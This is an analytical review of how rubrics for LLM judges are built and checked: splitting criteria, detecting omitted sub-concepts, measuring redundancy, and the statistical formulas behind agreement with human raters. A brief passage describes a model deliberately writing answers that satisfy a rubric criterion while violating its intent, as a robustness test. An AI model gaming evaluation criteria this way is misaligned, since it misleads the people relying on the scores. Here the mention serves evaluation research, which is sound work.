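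The full method gained 17.7 points over no rubric, but splitting accounts for only a small part of this. The largest gain, from 42.9% to 66.8%, came from showing the sample answers to the model that writes the criteria. Splitting and filtering then added 3.2 points with equal weights, or about 11 of the 350 pairs. The evidence for splitting is better on PPE, where splitting and filtering added 6.5 points on a far larger sample.

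The choice of sample answers also made a large difference. When all eight came from GPT-4o, RRD with equal weights reached only 57.4% on JudgeBench, less than 2 points above the judge without a rubric. Much of the gain therefore seems to depend on the answers from Gemini, a different and possibly stronger model. The judge without a rubric did not benefit from those answers, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of splitting.

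No ablation in the paper isolates the number of criteria. The closest one varies how many rejected proposals RRD allows before it stops, but the paper doesn't report how many criteria each setting produced. With equal weights, accuracy was 68.6% at 5 rejections, 67.4% at 10, 70.0% at 15 and 66.3% at 20. Accuracy showed no clear trend, and the best and worst settings differed by about 13 pairs. The main results use the setting of 15, which was the best of the four on this benchmark.

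Sun and colleagues ran RRD themselves on RubricBench, a set of pairs that are hard to tell apart. The judge scored 57.6% with RRD, slightly below the 59.0% it reached with criteria it had written in one go. With human-written criteria, it scored 83.1%. So on these pairs, the content of the criteria mattered far more than whether a model had split them.

### Atomic criteria and the rule for splitting

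The usual aim of splitting criteria is to make them atomic. Qian and colleagues define an atomic criterion as one with exactly one requirement that can fail independently. One criterion in an example from Shen and colleagues' prompt requires an answer to name George Washington as the first US president and to say that he served two terms. This criterion is not atomic, because an answer could meet one requirement without the other.

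This definition goes too far if applied literally. In "400 milligrams", the number and the unit can each be wrong, but a correct number with the wrong unit doesn't deserve half the credit. Splitting a criterion makes sense only if each part deserves credit on its own. Models also disagree about which criteria are atomic. Dixit and Hosseini (2026), in *Are We Grading Properly?*, had five models check whether the 1,135 criteria that doctors wrote for HealthBench Professional, a medical benchmark, were atomic. The share that each model called non-atomic ranged from 11.4% to 29.6%.

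Atomicity concerns each criterion alone, so a set of atomic criteria can still fail to match the meaning of the criterion it replaces. Qian and colleagues also require the children of a criterion to jointly preserve its full meaning, and each child to be a necessary part of it. The parent is then true exactly when all its children are true. A split can break this rule by leaving out part of the parent or by adding a requirement that the parent didn't contain.

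Qian and colleagues' system, ARTS-Hybrid, starts from overall quality and repeatedly splits the most important criterion that isn't yet atomic. It generates several sets of sub-criteria and keeps those that pass checks for preserved meaning, clarity and overlap. It then picks the set that best separates six sample answers of varying quality while keeping two judges' scores similar. With GLM-4.7-Flash as the judge, its rubrics beat a direct judgement on all six test sets, by 1 to 10 points. Removing the checks lowered accuracy on all four test sets where they tried this, by 1.5 to 14 points. This supports checking sub-criteria before using them, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the check for preserved meaning.

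Even the paper's own example, a school question about how an article connects to two parts of the book *Hidden Figures*, doesn't follow the rule completely. An ordinary generated rubric has four criteria, one of which covers both connections. ARTS-Hybrid splits that criterion cleanly into one for each connection, but it also adds two overlapping criteria that ask for supporting evidence, which the original criterion did not. If all criteria had equal weight, the connections' share of the score would rise from a quarter to two-thirds.

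### How splitting changes the meaning

Splitting a criterion can change what earns points even if the new criteria keep its wording. Dixit and Hosseini measured this on HealthBench Professional. They made each item in a criterion's list a separate criterion with an equal share of the points, then had the same judge grade the same answers again. If a 6-point criterion asks for at least one of three things, an answer with one of them gets 6 points before the split and 2 after. If the criterion asks for all three, an answer with two gets 0 points before the split and 4 after.

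The scores moved as this arithmetic predicts. In the affected conversations, splitting "at least one of" criteria lowered the score by 8.4 points when Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the judge and by 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 judged the same answers. Splitting "all of" criteria raised the score by 18.9 points. The effects reverse for criteria that subtract points. Splitting didn't change the ranking of the six models tested, so it matters most when someone uses the score itself, for example by comparing it with a pass mark.

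Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing the items as separate criteria, but this seems wrong when a criterion asks for "at least one of" them. If one safer painkiller is enough for the patient, an answer that names one shouldn't lose points for not naming three. Qian and colleagues' rule excludes such a split, because no single alternative is necessary. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the doctors may have intended the original wording, and no clinicians judged which scores were better.

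When an "all of" criterion is split, its score can change even if the children satisfy the rule, because adding up their verdicts gives partial credit that the parent did not. Preserving the parent's meaning therefore also depends on how the verdicts are combined.

RRD's published examples show larger changes of meaning. In one, the user asks for a sales email that is "as short as possible". The first list has 7 criteria, including a 100-word limit. The final list has 30 criteria but no word limit. One criterion still asks for concise language, but others ask for an analogy, case studies, technical details and an outline of the process, most of which a good short email would leave out.

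In another example, about the influence of Greek thought on science, an early criterion penalises answers that credit the Greeks with modern ideas such as peer review. But the final list rewards answers that identify how Greek debate shaped peer review. It also rewards the metaphor of a "cathedral of knowledge", which looks like a phrase from one of the sample answers. Shen and colleagues recognise that splitting criteria too far can produce ones that reflect quirks of the sample answers, and they rely on the overlap filter and the stopping rule to limit this. These examples suggest that the filter and the rule are not enough.

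According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, Zhang (2026) found that holistic judges with detailed rubrics did better than judges that checked atomic criteria on tasks where completeness matters. A judge that checks one small point at a time may miss a large omission.

### When to stop splitting

For PaperBench, Starace and colleagues kept splitting each requirement until they estimated that an expert who knew the paper could check it in under 15 minutes. They suggest that more reliable judges need less detailed rubrics, but they leave this for others to test.

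They tried a small version of the idea. Below a chosen depth in the tree, they merged all the requirements in each branch into one, which the judge scored between 0 and 1 instead of passing or failing each leaf. On the one submission they report, merging everything below depth 3 cut the grading cost to about a tenth and barely changed the overall score. They also saw cases where merging worked badly. Errors in different branches can cancel out and leave the overall score unchanged, so this result is weak evidence that the judge was right on each part.

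Later work gives some indirect support to the suggestion that weak judges need more detail. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to write rubrics for judges of different sizes. With a judge of 1.7 billion parameters, the model learned to write precise, narrow criteria, while judges with up to 32 billion allowed vague ones. Models trained with the rubrics were better when the judge was small, but the experiment did not measure agreement with people.

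A reference answer may also replace some of the detail in a rubric. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), removing the criteria and scoring levels made no measurable difference when the judges still had the official answer. Without it, their grades were further from the consensus reached with the full rubric, though more reasoning effort narrowed the gap. That consensus came from the judges themselves, so human raters might still have noticed a difference.

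A different weakness of RRD is that it splits a criterion when many sample answers meet it, even if the criterion describes exactly what people want. Eight competent answers to the ibuprofen question may all avoid dangerous advice. A criterion on dangerous advice cannot distinguish between them, but the rubric still needs it for a ninth answer that recommends a harmful dose. Fixed limits, such as Qian and colleagues' 16 criteria and three levels, keep a list from growing indefinitely but don't show that it is complete.

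It is safer to start with broad criteria and split one only for a specific reason, such as that the judge and human raters often disagree on it or that its parts need separate credit. Splitting has gone too far when a good answer could fail one of the new criteria without anyone thinking less of it.

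## Checking for missing sub-concepts

A judge can score answers consistently with a rubric that leaves out something people care about. For example, the short rubric for the ibuprofen question would give full marks to a correct and complete answer that patients can't follow if its clarity criterion were removed. Repeating the grading or adding judges would not expose the problem, because no remaining criterion covers clarity.

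In measurement theory, a score is reliable if it is consistent, and valid if it means what its users take it to mean. Samuel Messick's *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995) names two threats to validity. The first, construct under-representation, occurs when a test leaves out important parts of the construct, the quality it is supposed to measure. A missing sub-concept is an example of this. The second, construct-irrelevant variance, occurs when scores also depend on something else, as when poor readers lose marks on a test of subject knowledge.

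A test has content validity if it captures all relevant aspects of the construct it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies this definition to LLM judges. Test designers traditionally ask experts to check content validity, but Messick thought expert judgement was not enough on its own and also wanted evidence from the scores.

Agreement between judges is a poor guide to whether a rubric predicts what people prefer. *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics from six methods on four sets of human preferences. Judges agreed most when they used a 4-criterion rubric (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.58) and least when they used a 20-criterion one (0.32). Yet the two rubrics predicted human preferences about equally well, at 68.2% and 68.7%. This is weak evidence about the effect of the number of criteria, because on average only 3% of the 20 criteria applied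 to a given prompt.

Agreement with people does not prove that a rubric covers every sub-concept either. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) points out that a judge can match the human choice even when the rubric leaves the winner open. In an example from *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), two answers about hydration both met every criterion, but the judge picked one because it fitted "healthy hydration practices" slightly better, which no criterion mentioned. Because a judge can hide gaps in the rubric by filling them this way, it is better to look for omissions by calculating the score from the verdicts on each criterion than by letting the judge name a winner.

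### What an omission costs

A simple model illustrates how much an omission can lower agreement. Let the human score be the sum of correctness, completeness and clarity, each with a variance of 1. Suppose the rubric measures the parts it covers without error and adds them with equal weight. If every pair of parts correlates at *r*, each part has a covariance of 1 + 2*r* with the human score. A rubric that covers *m* of the three parts then correlates with the human score at √[*m*(1 + 2*r*) / (3 + 3(*m* − 1)*r*)]. For independent parts, this is √(*m*/3).

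The first two columns of results below use this formula. In the last two, completeness and clarity are negatively correlated, and correctness is independent of both.

| Parts covered | All independent | Each pair at 0.5 | Completeness and clarity at −0.5 | Completeness and clarity at −0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.85 |
| Correctness, completeness | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
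| All three | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Omitting a sub-concept does less harm when it rises and falls with the others, because scores on the others then partly reflect it. The omission does more harm when systems gain on one sub-concept at the expense of another. In the last column, adding a completeness criterion lowers agreement from 0.85 to 0.72, because the new criterion rewards thorough answers and no criterion penalizes them for being harder to follow. Adding a sensible, non-redundant criterion can therefore make a rubric worse until a criterion for the opposing sub-concept is added too.

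Both situations occur in practice. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) reports correlations of 0.54 to 0.74 between the scores that trained raters gave to different traits of the same essays. At those values, a score covering two of three parts would correlate with the full score at 0.95 to 0.97, so leaving out a trait would make little difference. Some of the correlation between traits may come from raters letting a general impression influence every score.

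In legal answers, completeness and precision look more like a trade-off. *Beyond Pointwise Scores* (Yu, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) compared five models' answers with answers written by legal experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 typically included nearly everything required, but the expert answer supported only about 42% of what they wrote. A Llama model fine-tuned on legal texts reached about 50% but left out more. A rubric that checked only completeness would miss the difference in how much was supported. The true trade-off may be smaller, since legal questions often have valid citations that the expert answer doesn't include.

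These correlations also depend on which systems wrote the answers. If developers train a model to score well on a rubric without a clarity criterion, its answers may become more complete but less clear, and an omission that used to be harmless would start to matter.

### Evidence from training on rubrics

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, tested rubrics by using them in training. An LLM judge scored answers from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, against the rubrics, and reinforcement learning trained the model to give higher-scoring answers. They tested the trained model on several benchmarks, including HealthBench, which scores answers with doctors' rubrics. Training does little to teach a model what its rubric omits, so a low HealthBench score can be a sign of missing criteria. This evidence is indirect because the score doesn't measure how well the judge agrees with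 people.

One version used the same four criteria for every prompt: the answer is correct, complete, concise and useful in practice. It did worse than criteria written for each prompt, which averaged 7.5 per prompt. The generic list seems to cover most of what matters but miss each prompt's specific requirements, so coverage has to be checked against those requirements as well as broad headings. The prompt-specific lists were also longer on average, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from specificity and how much from the number of criteria.

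*RubricRAG* found a similar pattern when judges chose between good and bad health answers. Both answers often met the general criteria, which produced many ties. Criteria written for each question separated the answers best. But the bad answers came from a model following rubrics for unrelated questions, which gives question-specific criteria an advantage.

Reference answers also helped. The table shows HealthBench scores after training with different rewards.

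| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

In all three rubric conditions, the judge read the criteria and returned a single score, so the gains don't come from judging each criterion separately. Basing the rubric on a reference answer added 3.9 points. A better rubric writer can make up part of that difference, since rubrics that GPT-4o wrote without reference answers led to a score of 34.2%.

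Yu and colleagues tested agreement more directly, using a judge whose criteria came from each expert answer. Its scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.78 with the experts' scores. A judge that gave a single overall score reached 0.35, and two general methods that rated precision and recall reached 0.42 and 0.48, even though these judges also saw the expert answer. The comparison somewhat favours the question-specific method, because the experts' scores, like its own, combined precision with a check of each criterion.

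Gunjal and colleagues report that rubrics helped small judges most. With Qwen 7B as the judge during training, the trained model scored 22.0% when the judge gave one overall rating and 26.7% when it used rubrics, a gain of 4.7 points. The gain was 0.1 points with the 14B judge, 0.8 with the 32B judge and 2.6 with GPT-4o mini, so it did not shrink steadily as judges got larger.

They also had judges of different sizes score about 3,000 pairs of health answers. Rubrics raised accuracy for every judge, and again the smallest gained most. In each pair, clinicians had approved the preferred answer, and the other was a copy that a model had deliberately made worse, so these were not ordinary human preferences. If the rubrics came from the same approved answers, they would be especially good for spotting what the copy lacked.

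### Asking raters for their reasons

The simplest way to look for missing sub-concepts is to ask raters, before they see the rubric, why they preferred an answer. A researcher then tries to match each reason to a criterion. If 30 of 100 reasons concern clarity and no criterion does, the rubric has a gap. A reason that matches only a very broad criterion may also point to a gap.

*Feedback-to-Rubrics* (2026) automates a version of this using experts' comments on particular passages. A model infers a rubric from the comments, tests whether the rubric predicts what the experts comment on, and revises it. Predicting comments is a harder test than matching reasons to criteria by hand, because a vague criterion can match many comments but predict few.

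However, people's stated reasons may not be their real ones. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 online participants choose between pairs of chatbot answers and explain their choices. In 200 trials, the explanation page presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. Participants failed to notice the swap in 91% of these trials, and many praised details of the answer they had rejected. Wu also cites an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people compared four identical pairs of stockings. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position.

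Wu's participants judged unfamiliar text, and some of their explanations still fitted their original answer. The reasons people give are therefore a good source of possible criteria, but a new criterion should stay in the rubric only if it improves agreement on other human ratings.

### Inspecting disagreements and damaged answers

Pairs where people clearly prefer one answer but the rubric scores the other higher can reveal sub-concepts that raters never mention. Pairs that tie on the rubric are especially useful. If both answers meet every criterion but most raters prefer the same one, those raters are probably responding to something the rubric doesn't measure.

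People and the rubric can disagree even when no sub-concept is missing. The judge may have misread an answer, the weights may be wrong, or the human label may be a mistake. Zhang and colleagues found that even with expert-written rubrics, judges sometimes recognised that an answer failed a requirement and chose it anyway. It helps to check the verdicts by hand first, and to read some pairs where people and the rubric agree. If the rejected answers are long in those pairs too, length doesn't explain the disagreements.

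A researcher can also check for missing sub-concepts by editing answers. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that a judge's verdict should stay the same when an edit leaves the relevant quality unchanged and change when a small edit alters it. Judges that scored 0.945 for staying stable scored only 0.319 for responding to real changes. To test whether a rubric covers clarity, someone could take a good answer about ibuprofen and replace its plain words with jargon. If raters mark it down but the rubric score doesn't change, either no criterion covers clarity or the judge isn't applying the one that does.

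Roy and colleagues had a model write answers meant to score well on a criterion while violating its intent. These attempts succeeded 46.4% of the time on the rubrics their method produced, and rewriting the criteria reduced this to 36.0%. Each attempt targeted one criterion, so another criterion in the same rubric might have caught the bad answer.

### Testing whether a holistic score adds anything

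Another test has the same model give each answer one overall (holistic) score without seeing the rubric. A regression then predicts the human rating from the rubric score and the holistic score. If using both scores predicts ratings of new answers better than the rubric score alone, the holistic score may contain something the rubric lacks.

In the model with three independent parts, suppose the rubric covers correctness and completeness but not clarity, and so correlates with the human score at 0.82. The holistic score reflects all three parts but correlates at only 0.71 because it is noisy. Combining the two raises the correlation to 0.87, because the holistic score carries some information about clarity. If the rubric measured all three parts perfectly, the holistic score would add nothing.

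Rubric scores contain errors, so adding a second score can improve the prediction of human judgement even when the rubric covers every sub-concept. If grading the answers again with the same rubric helps as much as adding the holistic score, the holistic score's benefit probably comes from averaging out errors. The holistic judge may also favour features such as length, as people do, so the regression should control for length. If the holistic score doesn't improve the prediction, that is only weak evidence that the rubric is complete, because the holistic judge may miss the same sub-concept.

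### Comparing with expert-written rubrics

A researcher can check a rubric for missing sub-concepts by having experts write their own rubrics independently and measuring how many of the experts' criteria it includes. Zhang and colleagues did this for five methods of generating rubrics. The experts mostly wrote four to six criteria per question, without seeing the answers, and the generated rubrics matched only 26% to 54% of these. A method that averaged 13.2 criteria matched 40%, only slightly more than the 35% matched by a method that averaged 4.4.

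As in Sun and colleagues' test on the same benchmark, the experts' rubrics raised accuracy substantially. Gemini 3 Flash scored 58.0% with its own rubrics and 85.3% with the experts'. Even with only two criteria drawn at random from each expert rubric, it scored 75.4%. The worse answer looks more polished in many of the pairs, so omissions from a rubric probably lower accuracy less on ordinary pairs.

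One user in the benchmark asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year", without giving an interest rate. The experts' rubric required the answer to ask for the rate. The generated rubric had no such criterion and checked the arithmetic instead, so the judge preferred an answer that assumed 3%.

Legal experts found far fewer omissions when Yu and colleagues had them review 979 generated criteria. They changed about 12% and added only 2%. The model had taken these criteria from expert answers that listed the required information, which makes omissions less likely. But the experts may also have missed some omissions, because a missing criterion is harder to notice when correcting an existing list. Having experts write their own rubrics before seeing the generated criteria is a stricter test.

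The measured share of missing criteria also depends on what counts as a match. In *RubricRAG*, 2.4% of the doctors' criteria had no match in the generated rubrics at a similarity threshold of 0.1, and 41.2% had none at a threshold of 0.2. A person should therefore check a sample of the matches before anyone relies on the measured share.

When a criterion is missing, it helps to know whether the model never proposed it or a later step discarded it. In Karkehabadi and colleagues' due-diligence tasks, the full candidate pools matched 87.6% of the experts' criteria, but the 60 highest-ranked candidates matched only 34.9%, even though the best choice of 60 would have matched the full 87.6%. Their ranking favoured candidates that resembled many others, so repeated ideas could push out rare but important ones. For criteria that the model never proposed, searching the documents in new ways, such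 as clause by clause, raised coverage by 6 to 10 points, while generating more candidates in the same way added at most 1.5. The same model generated the criteria and judged the matches, and no human checked them.

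## Checking for redundant criteria

Filling gaps in a rubric usually means adding criteria, and some of the new ones will overlap with existing ones. Whether this lowers the judge's agreement with humans depends on which criteria overlap and why.

### Repetition and correlation

Pooling lists from several models can produce criteria with identical wording, which are easy to spot. Paraphrases are harder to spot. In the nine-criterion rubric for the ibuprofen question, "It contains no factual errors" and "A pharmacist would find nothing to correct" share hardly any words, but nearly every answer that fails one will fail the other.

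A criterion can also repeat another by implying it. An answer with no factual errors must be right about ibuprofen, about lisinopril and about taking the two together. The reverse doesn't hold, since an answer could be right about both drugs and wrong about back pain. When criteria overlap like this, one mistake loses the answer several points. An answer whose only fault is a false statement about combining the drugs fails criteria 3 and 5, and almost certainly 6 and 7, so it scores 5 out of 9. An answer whose only fault is jargon scores 8. On the three-criterion rubric, both answers score 2 out of 3.

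This kind of repetition can be hard to notice in rubrics with negative points, because one criterion rewards an action and another penalises its absence. *RubricRAG* describes this as a recurring fault of its generated rubrics, but the doctors' rubric in its main example has it too. In that example, the user is in labour at a rural health post without a surgery unit. Four of the doctors' criteria concern getting help or reaching a better-equipped facility, and they account for 37 of the 75 positive points. A fifth subtracts 10 points if the answer fails to advise calling for help and preparing for transfer. The doctors may well have wanted transfer to dominate the score, but a single criterion with a large weight would have made that choice easier to see and question.

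Different sub-concepts can be correlated without being redundant. The essay traits in *LLM Judges as Raters* were strongly correlated, but a teacher would still want to know about each of them. Judges can add to such correlations through a halo effect, where a good impression on one point raises the verdicts on others. Rao and Callison-Burch have the judge assess each criterion in a separate call partly to reduce this effect.

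To tell whether two criteria repeat each other or only correlate, it helps to try writing an answer that meets one and fails the other. This is easy for correctness and clarity, however strongly they correlate in practice, but almost impossible for "no factual errors" and "nothing for a pharmacist to correct".

### Why even repetition produces a plateau

Suppose that all K criteria have the same variance, that each correlates *v* with the human score, and that each pair of criteria correlates *r*. The correlation between their sum and the human score is then

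*v*√K / √(1 + (K − 1)*r*).

This is a special case of a formula for questionnaires that *Measurement versus prediction in the construction of patient-reported outcome questionnaires* (Smits, van der Ark and Conijn, 2017) takes from a 1968 textbook by Lord and Novick. In the general formula, the numerator is the sum of the products of each item's standard deviation and its correlation with the outcome, and the denominator is the standard deviation of the total score. With equal items, the numerator is K*v* and the denominator is √(K + K(K − 1)*r*), in units of one item's standard deviation. Dividing both by √K gives the formula above.

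The table shows the result when each criterion alone correlates 0.4 with the human score.

| K | *r* = 0.3 | *r* = 0.6 | *r* = 1 (exact duplicates) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.55 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 20 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Limit | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.40 |

As criteria are added, agreement rises quickly, then levels off at *v*/√*r*. When the criteria overlap heavily, going from 5 to 20 adds only 0.02 to agreement, but agreement never falls. Redundancy spread evenly over a rubric therefore wastes computation without making the score worse. If agreement declines as K grows, the cause must be something other than evenly spread redundancy.

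The formula also limits how many useful criteria can be uncorrelated with each other. When *r* = 0, it becomes *v*√K. Since no correlation can exceed 1, at most six uncorrelated criteria can each correlate 0.4 with the human score. Smits and colleagues make this point in general terms and cite Lord and Novick's observation that a regression rarely has more than four or five meaningful predictors. That observation comes from psychological testing and may not hold for rubrics, but it is a reason to doubt that 30 criteria cover 30 separate things.

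Smits and colleagues also show that choosing items for consistency can make a questionnaire worse at prediction. They took ten questions from a depression questionnaire that 242 patients had answered, and selected five in two ways. One selection maximised Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how consistently the items vary together. The other maximised the correlation with a diagnosis from a clinical interview.

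| Questions | Cronbach's alpha | Correlation with diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Five chosen for consistency | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Five chosen for prediction | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| Full questionnaire of 20 | 0.93 | 0.40 |

The two sets of five had only one question in common. The set chosen for prediction predicted the diagnosis as well as the full questionnaire did. It included the question with the weakest correlation with the diagnosis, apparently because that question added information the others lacked. Smits and colleagues chose and tested the questions on the same patients, so the difference might be smaller on new patients. Still, pruning a rubric until its criteria agree with each other risks keeping redundant criteria and discarding those that cover something new.

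### Why uneven repetition lowers agreement

Repeating some sub-concepts more than others can lower a rubric's agreement with the human score. In the earlier model, the human score is the sum of correctness, completeness and clarity. If these three are independent and the rubric counts correctness *c* times and the other two once each, the rubric's score correlates with the human score at (*c* + 2) / √(3(*c*² + 2)).

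Repeating a criterion seven times has the same effect as giving it a weight of seven. *Beyond Simple Averaging* (Weber, Becker and colleagues, 2026) gives the weighted version of the formula, for combining several intelligence tests. The weighted formula's results matched those of 10,000 simulated scenarios almost perfectly.

The second column of the table uses the formula for independent parts. In the third column, each pair of parts correlates at 0.5. The last two columns also use independent parts, but add judge error to every correctness verdict, with the same variance as correctness itself. In one of these columns, each criterion has a separate error, and in the other, all criteria share the same error.

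| Times correctness counts | Independent parts | Parts correlate at 0.5 | Separate judge errors | Shared judge error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| 7 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

A rubric with seven criteria on correctness and one on each of the other two parts, like the long ibuprofen rubric, has an agreement of 0.73. A rubric with only two criteria, on different parts, reaches 0.82. With four criteria on correctness instead of seven, agreement is also 0.82, so counting correctness more than four times is worse than omitting a part. Nine criteria split evenly among the three parts would score 1.00, so the rubric's length doesn't cause the lower agreement.

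As with omissions, redundancy does less damage when the parts are more strongly correlated. At correlations like those between the essay traits, even sevenfold repetition would reduce agreement by less than 10%.

In the model, people also care equally about the three parts. If they instead gave correctness three times the weight of each of the others, a rubric that counted it three times would match their weights exactly, and one with a single criterion for each part would reach only 0.87. Removing repeats can therefore lower agreement if the repeats happened to match people's priorities. This is a reason to compare the original and pruned rubrics on human labels before choosing the shorter one.

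### Weak criteria and shared errors

Agreement can also fall because the later criteria are worse. A model that has to write 20 criteria probably starts with the most important ones and ends with minor points. Suppose a rubric has five criteria that each correlate 0.4 with the human score and 0.3 with each other, which gives an agreement of 0.60. If someone adds five that correlate 0.3 with each other and with the first five, but only 0.2 with the human score, agreement falls to 0.49, even though each new criterion is positively correlated with the human score. The new criteria would need an average correlation of at least 0.33 with the human score to keep agreement from falling.

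In hiring, too, adding a second or third predictor with equal weight can make a selection procedure less accurate than one good test alone. *A Tutorial on Mechanical Decision-Making for Personnel and Educational Selection* describes this risk, which arises when the extra predictors are weak and correlate fairly strongly with the others.

Uneven repetition does more harm when the judge makes the same error on several criteria, as the last column of the table shows. Independent errors partly cancel when the judge answers several versions of a question. But a judge with an outdated belief about ibuprofen will make the same mistake on every criterion that depends on that belief, so each paraphrase gives the mistake more weight.

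Wording can cause shared errors too. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), two judges from different companies made the same mistake on a negatively worded criterion, which an answer meets only if it does not ask the user for more information. Both passed an answer that consisted entirely of follow-up questions. One, Claude Haiku 4.5, correctly explained that the answer should fail and then marked the criterion as met. This was a single made-up test case, but a judge that gets one negative criterion wrong could easily get its paraphrases wrong too.

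### Measuring overlap in the text

A common way to look for repetition is to convert each criterion into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and group the criteria whose embeddings are close. This takes little compute and needs no graded answers, so it is useful for finding possible duplicates in a long list, but it is less useful for deciding which to merge. "What the answer states about ibuprofen is true" and the same sentence about lisinopril differ by one word but check different facts. The embeddings of the criteria on factual errors and on the pharmacist could be further apart, although these criteria check the same thing.

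*RubricRAG* measures overlap with Redundancy@τ, the share of pairs of criteria in a rubric whose similarity is greater than a threshold τ. A rubric of *n* criteria has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs. The table gives the average Redundancy@τ for rubrics that a model wrote with no examples and for those it wrote after seeing doctors' rubrics for similar questions.

| Threshold | No examples | With similar rubrics |
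|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.5% | 66.3% |
| 0.2 | 12.6% | 17.0% |

At both thresholds, rubrics written with examples appear to contain more repetition, which fits the mirrored criteria described above. But raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.2 changes the percentages far more than the choice of method does, and the paper doesn't name the similarity function used to compute them. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing rubrics under the same setting, but they can't show what share of a rubric is really redundant.

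The share of similar pairs also doesn't show whether the repetition does any harm. Suppose a short rubric has three criteria on correctness and one on each of the other two parts, while a long rubric has ten on each of the three parts. A similarity measure that flagged exactly the pairs about the same part would flag 30% of pairs in the short rubric and 31% in the long one. But in the model with independent parts and no judge error, agreement with people is 0.87 for the short rubric and 1.00 for the long one. Counting the criteria for each sub-concept is more informative because it shows where the repetition is.

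### Measuring overlap in the verdicts

Comparing verdicts can reveal redundant criteria that are worded differently. In *Beyond Black-Box Labels*, Rair, Goupil and colleagues (2026) measure the directed conditional overlap from criterion A to criterion B, which is the share of texts meeting A that also meet B. If nearly every text that meets A also meets B, but not the reverse, A may be a special case of B.

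Five language models answered nine yes-or-no questions about each of 4,699 sentences from commercial documents, such as whether the sentence promised a financial gain or suggested high quality. The questions belonged to three categories that were supposed to be mutually exclusive. Of the sentences that fitted any category, 44.6% fitted at least two. The two categories that overlapped most, performance and user experience, were also the ones that human experts confused most often. The overlap therefore pointed to a real problem with the categories, but it did not show whether their definitions were unclear or the sentences made both kinds of claim.

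Some of the overlap may come from how Rair and colleagues count. They count a criterion as applying to a sentence if at least one of the five models assigns it, so two criteria can overlap even if no single model assigned both. The paper acknowledges that the models may also judge alike because they were trained similarly.

The direction of the overlap needs more care than the paper suggests. The overlap in each direction is the number of sentences to which both criteria apply, divided by the number to which the first applies. The question about financial gain applied to 131 sentences and the one about quality to 1,130. If any sentences meet both, the overlap from financial gain to quality must therefore be 8.6 times the overlap from quality to financial gain, even if the two criteria are unrelated.

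A better comparison is with the base rate. Quality applied to 24% of all sentences, so chance alone would produce an overlap of about 24% from any other criterion to quality. The base rate matters even more for rubrics that good answers mostly pass. If 90% of answers meet each of two unrelated criteria, the overlap is about 90% in both directions. Measuring the overlap among failures avoids much of this problem, because failures are rarer and two unrelated criteria will seldom fail together.

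Even after this correction, verdicts on ordinary answers don't show whether criteria repeat each other or only correlate. We can test this with the edited answers used to find missing sub-concepts. If adding jargon changes only the clarity verdict, clarity and correctness are separate criteria for that judge. If adding a false statement changes four verdicts at once, those four criteria probably measure the same thing.

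### Dropping one criterion at a time

The most direct test is to remove a criterion and see whether the judge's agreement with people changes. Smits and colleagues describe a version for shortening questionnaires. They leave out each item in turn and calculate how well the remaining items correlate with the outcome. They then remove the item whose absence leaves the highest correlation, and repeat until the list is short enough.

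Removing only one criterion can be misleading because any repeats of it remain. In the model with seven criteria on correctness, dropping one of them raises agreement only from 0.73 to 0.75, while dropping six raises it to 1.00. Dropping the only criterion on clarity lowers agreement to 0.65. The check should therefore also drop criteria that look like repeats as a group, leaving one.

If removing a criterion doesn't change agreement, the criterion may be redundant or irrelevant, or every answer in the sample may have met it. The last was true of the earlier criterion on dangerous advice, which the rubric still needs. Any of these could explain why deleting criteria had little effect in *CDRRM*.

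Searching for the best subset also risks fitting the rubric to chance patterns in the human labels. Ten criteria have 1,023 possible subsets and 20 have more than a million, so the best subset will look better than it is unless the final test uses labels that the search did not.

### Filtering criteria by judge agreement

Some methods prune a rubric without human labels. *CalibratedRubric* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, July 2026), which Han and Kim cite in their October 2026 paper, presents one of these. The method estimates how measurable each criterion is, meaning how consistently different judges apply it. If all the judges agree on *a* of *n* graded answers, the estimate is (*a* + 1) / (*n* + 2), and the method keeps criteria above a threshold. For example, a criterion with agreement on 14 of 15 answers gets 0.88, which passes the strictest threshold of 0.80.

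On a legal benchmark with human labels, this filter raised the judges' kappa with people from 0.604 to 0.743. Agreement improved on the criteria that remained, but the total score didn't necessarily get closer to human opinion. Removing the criteria that judges find hard raises average agreement, just as removing the hardest questions raises an exam's average mark. On two financial datasets, the filter discarded more than half of the criteria. Measurability poorly predicted which criteria the judges would get right on the legal benchmark, where its correlation with human agreement was only 0.127. The correlations were 0.589 and 0.558 on the financial datasets, but the reference labels there came from language models.

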